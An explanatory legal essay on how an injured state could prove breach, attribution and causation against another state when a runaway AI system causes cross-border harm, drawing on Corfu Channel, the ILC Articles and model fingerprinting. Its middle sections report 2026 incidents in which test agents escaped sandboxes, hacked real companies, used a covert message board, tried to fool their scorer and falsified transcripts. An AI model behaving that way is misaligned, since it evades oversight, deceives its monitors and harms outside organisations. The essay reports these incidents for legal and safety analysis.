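# Proving breach and causation when a runaway AI system causes harm across borders

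## What the injured state has to prove

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when one state has wronged another and what it then owes. Legal scholars have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence, but it would be hard to apply to a runaway AI system, which acts outside the control of the people who built or run it and may copy itself to other machines. If such a system does damage abroad, the state that suffered the harm (the injured state) may bring a claim against a state that it blames (the respondent state). No international court had decided such a claim by December 2026, so the law has to come from older cases, chiefly those about sea mines, smelter fumes and a seized embassy. Incidents such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provide the facts.

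In a hypothetical case, a company in State A (the developer) trains an AI system and loses control of it. Copies spread to data centres in State B and State C, and together they shut down State V's power grid, causing a two-week blackout. State A is the state of origin, B and C are host states, and V is the injured state. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the cross-border threats that AI agents can amplify. V may have complaints against all three other states, but A is the natural first target because the system came from there.

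### Two elements and a duty to repair

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts that codifies international law. Courts treat many of the Articles as custom, the unwritten law that binds states generally, although the Articles are not a treaty. A longer version, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), explains the reasoning behind each article.

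Under Article 1, a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts. Such an act has two elements under Article 2. The conduct, whether an action or an omission, must be attributable to the state, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. Attribution here means legally treating what somebody did as the conduct of the state, which is different from technically tracing an activity to the machine, model, account or developer behind it. Even if investigators traced the blackout in V to the developer's own servers beyond any doubt, the conduct might still not be attributable to State A.

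The duty to repair is a separate question from breach. Under Article 31, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury that its wrongful act caused, whether the damage is material or moral. The classic statement comes from the *Factory at Chorzów* case of the 1920s, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" as far as possible. According to the International Law Commission, a factual link between the wrong and the injury is necessary but not enough, because reparation does not cover injury that is too remote.

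The Articles are secondary rules, which govern the consequences of a breach, so V has to identify the obligation A broke in the primary rules found in treaties and custom. V does not generally have to prove that A meant to do harm or that damage occurred, though a particular obligation may require either. Under Article 3, an act can be wrongful internationally even if it was lawful under domestic law. If A's parliament never required safety tests, A cannot answer V's claim by showing that the developer broke no statute.

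### Who ran the system

Suppose first that a military cyber command in State A ran the system. The command is an organ of the state, so under Article 4 its conduct is the state's conduct. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that the system's autonomy does not change this, because the rule does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the individual action. Attribution is harder to prove if the state worked through a company. Article 8 then requires that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, where financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, were not enough. A government contract with the developer, or a subsidy, would fall well short of that test.

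Even a military system's conduct is harder to attribute to the state than Nayak and colleagues suggest if the system has escaped control, because their argument fits a weapon that does roughly what its operators authorised. The International Law Commission, writing in 2001, took it that an act of the state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group, and no official chose what an escaped system did. Article 7 does attribute conduct to the state when an organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. But the drafters had officials and public bodies in mind, and it is an open question whether a program counts as part of the organ that fielded it. V would do better to rely on human conduct, pleading that officials built the system, deployed it and failed to confine it. Boutin similarly argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial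 intelligence* that a state can incur responsibility for failures during development or procurement, before anyone deploys the system.

In the A, B, C and V case the developer is a private company, and the conduct of private persons is not, as such, attributable to the state. The International Law Commission gives two reasons for not making each state answerable for all its nationals and companies. Responsibility should attach to the state as an organisation, and people who act on their own account are not its agents. A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. After gunmen killed members of an international boundary commission on Greek territory in 1923, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminal. The International Court of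 Justice reasoned similarly in 1980, after militant students had seized the United States embassy in Tehran. The students were not acting for Iran at the time of the seizure, but the Iranian authorities had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing, so Iran was responsible for its own inaction.

So the developer's blunder is not State A's blunder. A's wrong, if there was one, lies with its own organs: a regulator that never inspected the developer, say, or a ministry that received a warning and filed it. Attribution becomes almost trivial in this version, since regulators and ministries plainly belong to the state. Nearly all the difficulty moves to the element of breach. (A could also take on the developer's conduct under Article 11 by acknowledging and adopting it as its own, but it is hard to see why any government would do that after a blackout abroad.)

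The private version is more likely, because companies train and run most of the strongest AI systems. The race described in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) is largely between companies such as OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The private version is also harder to prove. If a state ran the system itself, V needs to show who operated it and that the operation broke a rule. If the state only failed to supervise, V has to show what officials knew, what they could reasonably have done, and that doing it would have made a difference, which is a claim about events that never happened. However, V does not have to show that A ordered or controlled anything. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Albania had to pay the United Kingdom for failing to warn ships of mines that it had not itself laid. A careful claimant who suspects a hidden government role would plead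 both versions, with failure to prevent as the fallback.

### When a duty to prevent is breached

V still needs a primary rule that obliged A to prevent this sort of harm, and no AI treaty obviously supplies one. Druzin and colleagues find that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, does not specifically address catastrophic loss of control. They argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle (the idea that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the possible harm is grave) nevertheless require states to regulate the risk of human extinction from AI. That argument is ambitious, and they concede that the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle are disputed. V's claim concerns a two-week blackout, so it can rely on older law.

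Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, identify two general duties that apply to AI, including AI in private hands. One is the *Corfu Channel* principle, under which a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Knowledge here includes constructive knowledge, meaning what the state should have known. The other is the no-harm principle, which requires states to prevent, as far as feasible, significant cross-border harm to persons, property or the environment. A risk can be enough to trigger this duty, and even a small probability counts if the possible harm is disastrous.

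A can raise an objection under each duty. On knowledge, Coco and Dias imagine a state that lets companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups in another state which the software was never trained to recognise. They reason that the first state should have known of the danger, since it is well known that AI fails outside its training data. If the same reasoning applied to runaway systems, knowledge would be very easy to prove, because every government has heard that AI systems can misbehave. A court may well require knowledge of a more specific danger, as in Albania's case, which concerned particular mines in particular waters. Under the no-harm principle, A can dispute whether the harm is covered. The International Law Commission limited its draft articles on preventing transboundary harm to physical uses of territory with physical effects abroad. Coco and Dias answer that state practice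 has extended the principle to some non-physical harm, such as lost revenue. A blackout has physical effects, but this one reached V through a network, and A would certainly raise the point.

A has a weaker defence if it argues that a private company caused the harm. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that the law of the sea holds states to a stringent standard of due diligence in keeping activities under their jurisdiction or control from polluting other states. Due diligence means taking reasonable measures against a known or foreseeable harm, without guaranteeing success. *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States' legal obligations*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that states' climate duties include regulating private actors. An advisory opinion on greenhouse gases does not bind A in a dispute over software,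 but V's lawyers would surely cite it.

Under Article 14(3), a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs, and the breach lasts for as long as the event continues and remains out of line with the obligation. Suppose that the system escapes in March, the copies reach B and C in April, and V's grid fails in June. Even if A's regulator has been inadequate since January, A breaches its duty to prevent the blackout only in June. Coco and Dias apply the same timing to the *Corfu Channel* principle. For the no-harm principle, they also require that the state of origin has failed to compensate the victim, which would put the breach later still. The International Law Commission accepts that a rule may instead require precautions as such, so that a state breaks it by neglecting them even if no harm follows. A treaty that obliged states to inspect AI developers could be drafted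 that way, and V could then complain in January.

Article 14(3) does not impose strict liability. The International Law Commission describes duties of prevention as usually best-efforts duties, which require a state to take all reasonable or necessary measures but not to guarantee that the event will never happen. V must therefore prove both that the blackout happened and that A's regulator was inadequate. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over fumes that drifted from a smelter in Canada into the United States, the breach lasted as long as the pollution did, and in such cases failing to suppress the harm can aggravate the breach. If A has a means of disabling the copies and does not use it during the two weeks, its legal position worsens each day. Article 30 also requires A to stop a continuing breach, whatever compensation it eventually pays.

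### Where the claim could go

The obvious forum is the International Court of Justice, but it hears disputes only between states, so V could not sue the developer there, and both states must consent. A state can consent by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, by joining a treaty whose disputes clause names the Court, or by making a standing declaration under Article 36 of the Court's Statute, often with exceptions. V and A could also set up an arbitral tribunal, as the United States and Canada did for the Trail smelter. The United Nations General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but that would not decide V's claim. If A refuses both the Court and arbitration, V can still use diplomacy or countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards A to press it to comply. The International Law Commission allows countermeasures only against a state that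 is in fact responsible for a wrong, so V needs its proof even if no judge hears the case.

### The chain of facts

Put together, these rules give V five things to establish against State A, each of which rests on the one before.

1. Origin. The copies that shut down the grid descend from the system that the developer lost in State A. Without this V has no reason to accuse A rather than any other state with an AI industry.
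2. Knowledge. A's authorities knew of the danger or should have known. V might show that they knew such systems could escape, or that they knew this one had. The date is critical, since a warning that arrived after the grid failed could not have helped to prevent the failure.
3. Inadequate measures. There were reasonable steps open to A that it did not take. It might have inspected the developer earlier, ordered it to disable the system, or simply warned B, C and V.
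4. Causal link. A's failure led to the blackout. The usual starting point is the but-for test, which is the question whether the harm would have happened without the wrongful conduct, and it fits omissions awkwardly.
5. Extent of damage. V must show which losses the blackout produced and what they are worth. Losses that are too remote do not count, and V recovers less if it failed to take reasonable steps to limit the damage or if its own negligence contributed.

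The blackout both completes the breach under Article 14(3) and is the injury to be measured under Article 31. If V proves that A fell short but cannot prove that better supervision would have prevented the blackout, a court can still declare the breach without awarding compensation for the damage. V could build a parallel case against B or C, but that case would depend on when the host state learned of the copies on its territory and what it did next.

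V's grid operators have the records of the damage, but others hold the rest of the evidence V needs. Data-centre companies in B and C have the traces of the copies, the developer has the training and security logs, and A has the files showing what its officials knew and when.

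## Tracing the harm to a developer and a state

State V must first prove that the copies that shut down its grid descend from the system the developer lost in State A. Investigators faced much the same problem in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software) broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Within days, Hugging Face had worked out what the agents had done, but not whose they were.

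### The July 2026 intrusion

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which runs from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. They escaped, took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as their base. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The only customer content they read was five datasets, apparently connected with the exercises.

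Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had by then a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous system was behind them, but did not know which model powered it. The company thought somebody might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercially hosted model, or might be running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. It had also gone to law enforcement. With the evidence Hugging Face had on 16 July, V could have proved the attack and much of the damage, but could not have named a developer, let alone a state.

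The fuller reconstruction followed later in July and covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face rebuilt them largely from logs on the hijacked program at Modal, then compared them with its own records. Much of its best evidence therefore came from a third party's machine, and it retrieved some of those logs while it was fighting off the intrusion.

Hugging Face could not establish everything itself. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that Hugging Face did not name the software the agents had used to reach the internet, and that OpenAI supplied the name. Hugging Face also inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*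 that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's inference was sensible but partly wrong, and it could not have found the mistake from its own servers.

Both companies are American, so no claim between states arose. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. An American official who suspected a foreign model in the four days after 16 July could not have ruled one out from the evidence that Hugging Face published that day.

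### How OpenAI found out

Published accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its role and when it first made contact with Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the agents were its own and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), the company realised the agents were its own only after Hugging Face's post, and the two companies first spoke about the hack on or around 20 July. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI made contact on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the date as 17 July.

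Most of the disagreement goes away if there were two contacts and two discoveries. On 17 July OpenAI approached Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Reuters' sources, who included Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, either did not know of that inquiry or did not count it. The contact on 20 July was the first in which OpenAI had anything to report. (Willison's date is a day earlier than OpenAI's, but the written report is later and more specific than the talk, so 17 July is probably right.)

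On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials on the company's own network. This is presumably what OpenAI meant when it wrote that it had found the activity internally. OpenAI had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face until the next day, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in its response to the attack, and had found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

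The two companies identified the source by comparing their records, which agreed on the credentials, the storage account and the server name. Neither company could have done it alone. They were also lucky, because the alert of 19 July came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have continued for some time to believe it was only a concerned customer.

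OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store as an improvised message board, and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the store. They closed that route, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents found another way out. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

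In its technical report, the company accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Such an admission from a developer would help V, but it would bear on State A's responsibility only if someone had told A's officials about the signals or the officials should have asked. American authorities can at least ask. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other state attorneys general had told it to preserve documents.

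### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the message board, and that about 700 of these agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public.

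The main figures look solid because the investigators could compare a copy of the message board with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. They looked for the agent that wrote each of 100 sampled messages and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

The details in the transcripts are less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded action differed from the one the agent had taken. Every case they found was a small test and easy to spot, and the agents were apparently trying to deceive the automated scorer, not human readers. But the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the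 monitors read a different record from the transcripts the investigators received. V's lawyers would want to know which record was the original.

Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them, and counsel for a respondent state could raise this in cross-examination.

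A court would also ask whether the investigators were independent. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, did not let them query the research model, and could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of their work. It also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that a worry about deterring other developers from inviting investigators in influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting.

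All this happened with a developer that cooperated, inviting the investigators back twice and giving them more data when they asked. V could not count on the same cooperation from a company whose government it was suing.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, the model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company unknown to the model. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the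 break-in.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to Meta's chief executive. Meta blamed an outside testing company, Irregular, for giving the model internet access by mistake, in a statement reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Willison (2026), who keeps a running list of such incidents, notes that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May and that Google knew by July. Google had not thought the break-ins worth disclosing and confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it.

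In several of these cases, the developer knew of the harm before the victim did, or the victim did not know at all. Hugging Face caught the intruder within days, but it employs many AI specialists, and an ordinary electricity company might not notice a similar intrusion.

Some incidents on Willison's list crossed borders. OpenAI's agents defaced a German wiki, for instance. In October a journalist reporting from the Australian parliament quoted an OpenAI executive on monitoring the company had added since "the Medicare breach". If that refers to a breach of Australia's public health insurance scheme, the incident would matter far more between governments than a vandalised wiki.

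### Four places of origin

When V alleges that the system "came from" State A, V may mean that the developer trained it there, that the developer lost control of it there, that commands passed through machines there, or that copies of the model were running there. Each of these could have happened in a different country.

| Place | July 2026 intrusion | V's blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI | The developer in State A |
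| Loss of control | OpenAI's test environment | The developer's servers in State A |
| Relay | A Modal customer's program, an outside storage account, public web services | Possibly anywhere |
| Running copies | OpenAI's own computers | Data centres in States B and C |

In July the agents ran as OpenAI's own test workloads and reached outwards through other people's machines. The evidence was so rich mainly because this setup gave OpenAI a transcript of what each agent did, even during attacks on others. V is in a worse position, because a copy running in a data centre in State B no longer writes to the developer's logs. At best, the developer's records end with a large outgoing transfer, which V has to match to an incoming one in B's records.

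A model can also be trained in one country and escape control in another. Between 25 and 28 July the UK government's AI Security Institute ran tests in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, sometimes against real people and organisations. The institute knew of no resulting harm. Willison notes that most of these agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, an American company. If they had damaged something in a third country, that country would have had good reason to look to the UK before the United States, since a British public body had chosen the task, granted the internet access and switched off the safeguards. Similarly, a developer based in State A may lose control of its model on the machines of a testing contractor, such as Irregular, in State D, so that the developer is in one state and the loss of control occurred in another.

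For a claim that a state failed to prevent harm, the place where control was lost will usually matter most, because the state there had the best chance to inspect or stop the operation. The place of training matters less, and may hardly matter for an open-weight model that thousands of strangers download. A state that merely hosted a relay has the weakest connection, at least until someone tells it what the relay is carrying.

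### What each trace can prove

V can use a network address to identify the last machine that contacted its grid, and usually the data centre that houses it. This helps V find host states and establish when events happened, but it rarely lets V trace the contact further back. In July, an investigator who stopped at the addresses might have blamed Modal, whose platform the agents had not compromised, or Modal's customer, whose only fault was leaving its system unsecured. The server name that helped to identify OpenAI was more informative, but it helped because OpenAI recognised it.

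The names on accounts can be just as misleading. The July agents used real Hugging Face users' credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet. In the British tests, an agent opened one account, then opened a second while posing as another person to vouch for the first. Payments are harder to fake, but small operations may not need any. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that did not require one. But when a copy runs on rented processors for months, somebody has to pay the bill, unless the copy steals the capacity. Billing records could then show when the copy arrived and perhaps whose money paid for it.

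An account can also help investigators link two sets of events, even if nobody knows who opened it. In July, the storage account turned up in both companies' investigations and so connected them. Identifiers attached to each agent would make such links easier to establish, although an escaped system might well discard them.

Cloud providers hold the records V needs most from States B and C. A provider can usually establish when a machine started, which customer rented it and how much data went in and out. It can also preserve the disk if it acts quickly. A disk that still holds the model's files would be the best physical evidence for V, because experts could compare them directly with the developer's files, and an exact match between files that large could not be a coincidence. The match would not show whether the system copied itself out or a thief or careless employee copied it, and the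 nature of A's failure to supervise depends on which of these happened. Speed matters because the agents in July used many short-lived machines, and a provider that wipes a machine after a few days will have nothing to give a government that asks three months later.

Only the developer's own logs would let V reconstruct when control was lost, what the system was doing at the time, and which alarms the staff ignored. Anthropic found all three of its incidents in its own transcripts. But V would be relying on a company with strong reasons to minimise its role, and perhaps to blame thieves. Even an honest developer may not know what its logs contain. Reuters reported that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

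If the developer will not cooperate, V can try to identify the model from characteristic features of the output or files it left behind. This is called model fingerprinting, and in 2025 it worked well in the laboratory. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five well-known chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) identified the model behind an application by asking it carefully chosen questions. It could distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight exchanges.

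Showing which model a copy came from is a separate problem, because somebody may have retrained or altered the copy since it left the developer. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was derived from another by comparing their answers, on collections of more than 600 models. When their method identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95% of the time, and it found 80 to 90% of the derivations that existed.

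V could not expect results like these. A classifier that chooses among five chatbots will choose one of the five even if a sixth wrote the text. Questioning a model requires a copy that still runs and will answer. The July agents left mostly commands and encrypted payloads on the victim's side, and these look nothing like ordinary chatbot prose. Agents that falsify their own transcripts might also try to hide which model they run on. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues tested how a human operator could do this. They completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes without making the model much less useful.

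Correctly fingerprinting a model also doesn't show who was directing it. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a campaign against at least 14 companies in which human attackers set the goals and Anthropic's Claude carried out most of the work. An investigator who correctly traced that campaign to Claude would have been wrong to conclude that Anthropic had lost control of the model.

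### What a fingerprint match is worth

Suppose that V's experts recover text that the copies wrote, and that 200 models could have written it, all equally likely before any test. The experts compare the text with the fingerprint of the model from State A. The test reports a match 95% of the time if that model wrote the text, and 1% of the time if any other model did. If the test reports a match, the probability that the model from State A wrote the text is about 32%, not the roughly 95% that many people would assume.

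To see why, imagine 20,000 such cases, 100 for each model. In the 100 cases where A's model wrote the text, the test reports 95 matches. In the other 19,900 cases it reports a match 1% of the time, which makes 199 false matches. That gives 294 matches in all, of which only 95 are right:

0.95 / (0.95 + 199 × 0.01) = 0.95 / 2.94 ≈ 0.32

The test is good, but there are so many innocent models that even a rare error produces more false matches than true ones.

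A second piece of evidence could be an entry in a cloud provider's records that links the copy to the developer. If investigators would find such an entry in 90% of the cases where A's model was the source and in 2% of the cases where it was not, about 85.5 of the 95 true matches would also have the entry, compared with only about 4 of the 199 false matches. The probability that A's model is the source would rise to 85.5 out of 89.5, or about 96%, which is a strong case even though neither piece of evidence is conclusive alone.

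This works only if the second record is independent of the first. If the provider labelled its entry with the developer's name because V's experts had already told it about the fingerprint, the entry adds nothing and the figure stays at 32%. The same is true of a record that the system could have planted. The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records was persuasive because each company had collected its own records before the two sets were compared.

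V's lawyers should also ask their experts about the rate of false matches, which is often left out when a test's accuracy is given as a single figure. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would lift the first result only from 32% to 33%, while cutting false matches from 1% to 0.1% would lift it to 83%. A shorter list of suspects would also help. If only 12 models were capable of the attack, the original test would give about 90%, though State A would argue that the list should be longer.

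Related models change the calculation. Suppose four of the 199 other models are versions of the suspect from the same developer, and each has a 60% chance of matching its fingerprint. The chance that V has the exact model drops to about 18%, but the chance that it has the right developer is now about 63%. That may be enough for V, since its complaint is about how A supervised the company. If the four relatives are instead copies of an open-weight model, modified by strangers in other countries, the chance that V has the right developer also drops to about 18%.

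### From a territory to a state

Even if V proves that the copies came from the developer's servers in State A, that would not by itself make the blackout A's act in law. Governments have discussed this gap for years in connection with ordinary hacking. In 2015, a United Nations group of governmental experts from 20 states on information technology and international security agreed that an activity's apparent origin in a state's territory or computer infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself to attribute the activity to that State". It added that those who accuse a state of organising wrongful acts should substantiate the accusation. A later group, with experts from 25 states, repeated both points in 2021. The reports are not binding, but the United States, China and Russia, which rarely agreed on much, took part in both groups.

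The experts had good reason to be careful, because an intruder can easily work through machines in another country. The 2021 group recommended considering an incident's technical features, scale and wider context, along with the results of consultations between the states concerned. It also accepted that a third state is not responsible for an incident merely because the incident came from its territory. B and C could rely on that passage. Having copies in their data centres does not make the blackout their act, just as a Modal customer's carelessness did not make Modal the intruder in July.

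State A would certainly quote the 2015 sentence, but it helps A less than it appears to, because it only covers attributing the activity to the state. If V complains instead that A's regulator failed to prevent the harm, V has to prove, among other things, that the activity originated in A's territory. The experts wrote "in itself", so V can combine territory with other evidence. Territory may also be some evidence of what a state knew, as it was in the case against Albania.

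The 2015 group recommended, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The 2021 group explained that a state which is aware of such activity, or receives notice of it in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to address it. V should therefore notify A, B and C as soon as it has an address to give them, even if it cannot yet say whose system is responsible. Under the 2021 text, a state can acknowledge the notice without conceding that its contents are true. A might still object that the norm does not apply, because only states and certain other international bodies can commit internationally wrongful acts, and a private company's runaway system is neither. V can answer with the no-harm principle, which does not require the activity itself to be an international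 wrong.

The sentence of 2015 is a real obstacle if V alleges that A's government was secretly running the system. V could use fingerprints, addresses and server logs to trace the system to a building in State A, and perhaps to a particular company, but would then need orders, contracts, testimony from somebody who was there or similar evidence to link the system to the government. The British tests of July 2026 would have been much easier to attribute, because the institute that ran them is part of the government and published the account itself.

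## The Corfu Channel inference from exclusive territorial control

State V also has to prove what State A's authorities knew, and the best evidence of that is in A's own offices. The United Kingdom had the same problem with Albania after mines crippled two British warships in 1946. It won on circumstantial evidence, and lawyers still start with the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) when they have to prove from outside what a government knew.

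### The mines and the suspects

On 22 October 1946, four British warships left the port of Corfu and sailed north through the strait between the Greek island and Albania. The Royal Navy had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945. Outside the Bay of Saranda, in Albanian waters, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. Another destroyer, *Volage*, took her in tow and struck a second one. By the British count, 44 men died and 42 suffered injuries. Three weeks later British minesweepers went back without Albania's consent and cut 22 moored mines of a German type known as GY. (The judges later found unanimously that this sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.)

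The Court first had to decide whether the ships had hit mines from this field. Albania suggested that they had struck stray floating mines, or that somebody had laid the field after 22 October. But the damage fitted moored mines carrying about 600 pounds of explosive, like those the minesweepers found, and both ships had struck them just where the field lay. If the field was laid later, the ships must have hit at least two other mines of that kind that had survived the earlier sweeps fairly close together, which the Court thought too improbable to accept. V's experts have a similar first task in matching the copies in States B and C to the developer's files.

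The United Kingdom never formally dropped its allegation that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. The United Kingdom mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships at Sibenik and that the ships had sailed about 18 October. The Court sent two naval experts to Sibenik to check his account. It found that even what Kovacic had seen himself did not prove who laid the mines off Saranda, and that the rest of his testimony was hearsay. It also found that a treaty of friendship between Albania and Yugoslavia did not prove that they had committed a crime together. The Court required more certainty for so grave a charge, and the minelayers remained unknown.

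Britain's only remaining argument was that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A similar argument would suit V, because V may never learn how the system got out.

### From control to inference

The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of the waters where the mines lay did not by itself prove that Albania knew, or ought to have known, of the minelaying or of the people behind it. Control of territory alone does not make a state responsible even prima facie (that is, unless it proves otherwise), and it does not shift the burden of proof.

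Exclusive territorial control does affect the evidence, however, because the state also controls access to the witnesses, records and places in its territory, so a foreign victim often cannot get direct proof. The Court therefore allowed the victim to rely more freely on inferences of fact, which are conclusions drawn from other facts that the victim has proved. It gave special weight to a series of linked facts that lead logically to a single conclusion, but the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

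The Opinio Juris blog post *Error 404 Responsibility Not Found*, which deals with cyber operations, distinguishes between the burden, the method and the standard of proof. In *Corfu Channel* the Court relaxed only the method. The United Kingdom still had to prove firmly that Albania knew about the minefield, but it could do so without a document or a confession.

Judge Alvarez, who was in the majority, would have gone further and treated a state as knowing, or as having a duty to know, of harmful acts in any part of its territory where it has local authorities. V would win easily under that rule, since A has authorities in the city where the developer works, but the Court did not adopt it. The Court was similarly cautious in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, when the United States argued that Iran's control of the area from which a missile had been fired was enough to make Iran responsible.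 One of the official positions in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a collection of states' views kept by a NATO-accredited research centre, applies the same caution to cyber operations, citing the 1949 judgment. V therefore needs facts about A's officials as well as a location.

### How the Court found that Albania knew

Albania had kept a close watch on the strait since May 1946. It insisted in diplomatic notes that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and on 15 May one of its coastal batteries fired at two British cruisers for twelve minutes. Captain Ali Shtino, who commanded the coastal defences for about two weeks before the explosions, testified that the lookout posts were under orders to report every movement in the channel. By the end of the case, both sides accepted that the minefield was recent, so somebody must have laid it while Albania was watching. That made Albania's claim of ignorance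 somewhat improbable from the start.

The Court also found Albania's later conduct suspicious. After the British sweep in November, Albania sent two telegrams to the United Nations protesting about the British ships. It did not protest about the minefield, which would have seriously violated Albanian sovereignty if an outsider had laid it. It also did not warn ships about the mines. Greece immediately appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania held no inquiry. The Court said this conduct could be explained if Albania knew of the minelaying and wanted the circumstances to stay secret.

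A second series of facts concerned what a lookout could have seen. Heights above the Bay of Saranda overlook both the bay and the strait, and the channel runs close to the shore. The Court's experts, naval officers from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, calculated that the minelayers needed two to two and a half hours to lay two carefully placed rows of mines. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast.

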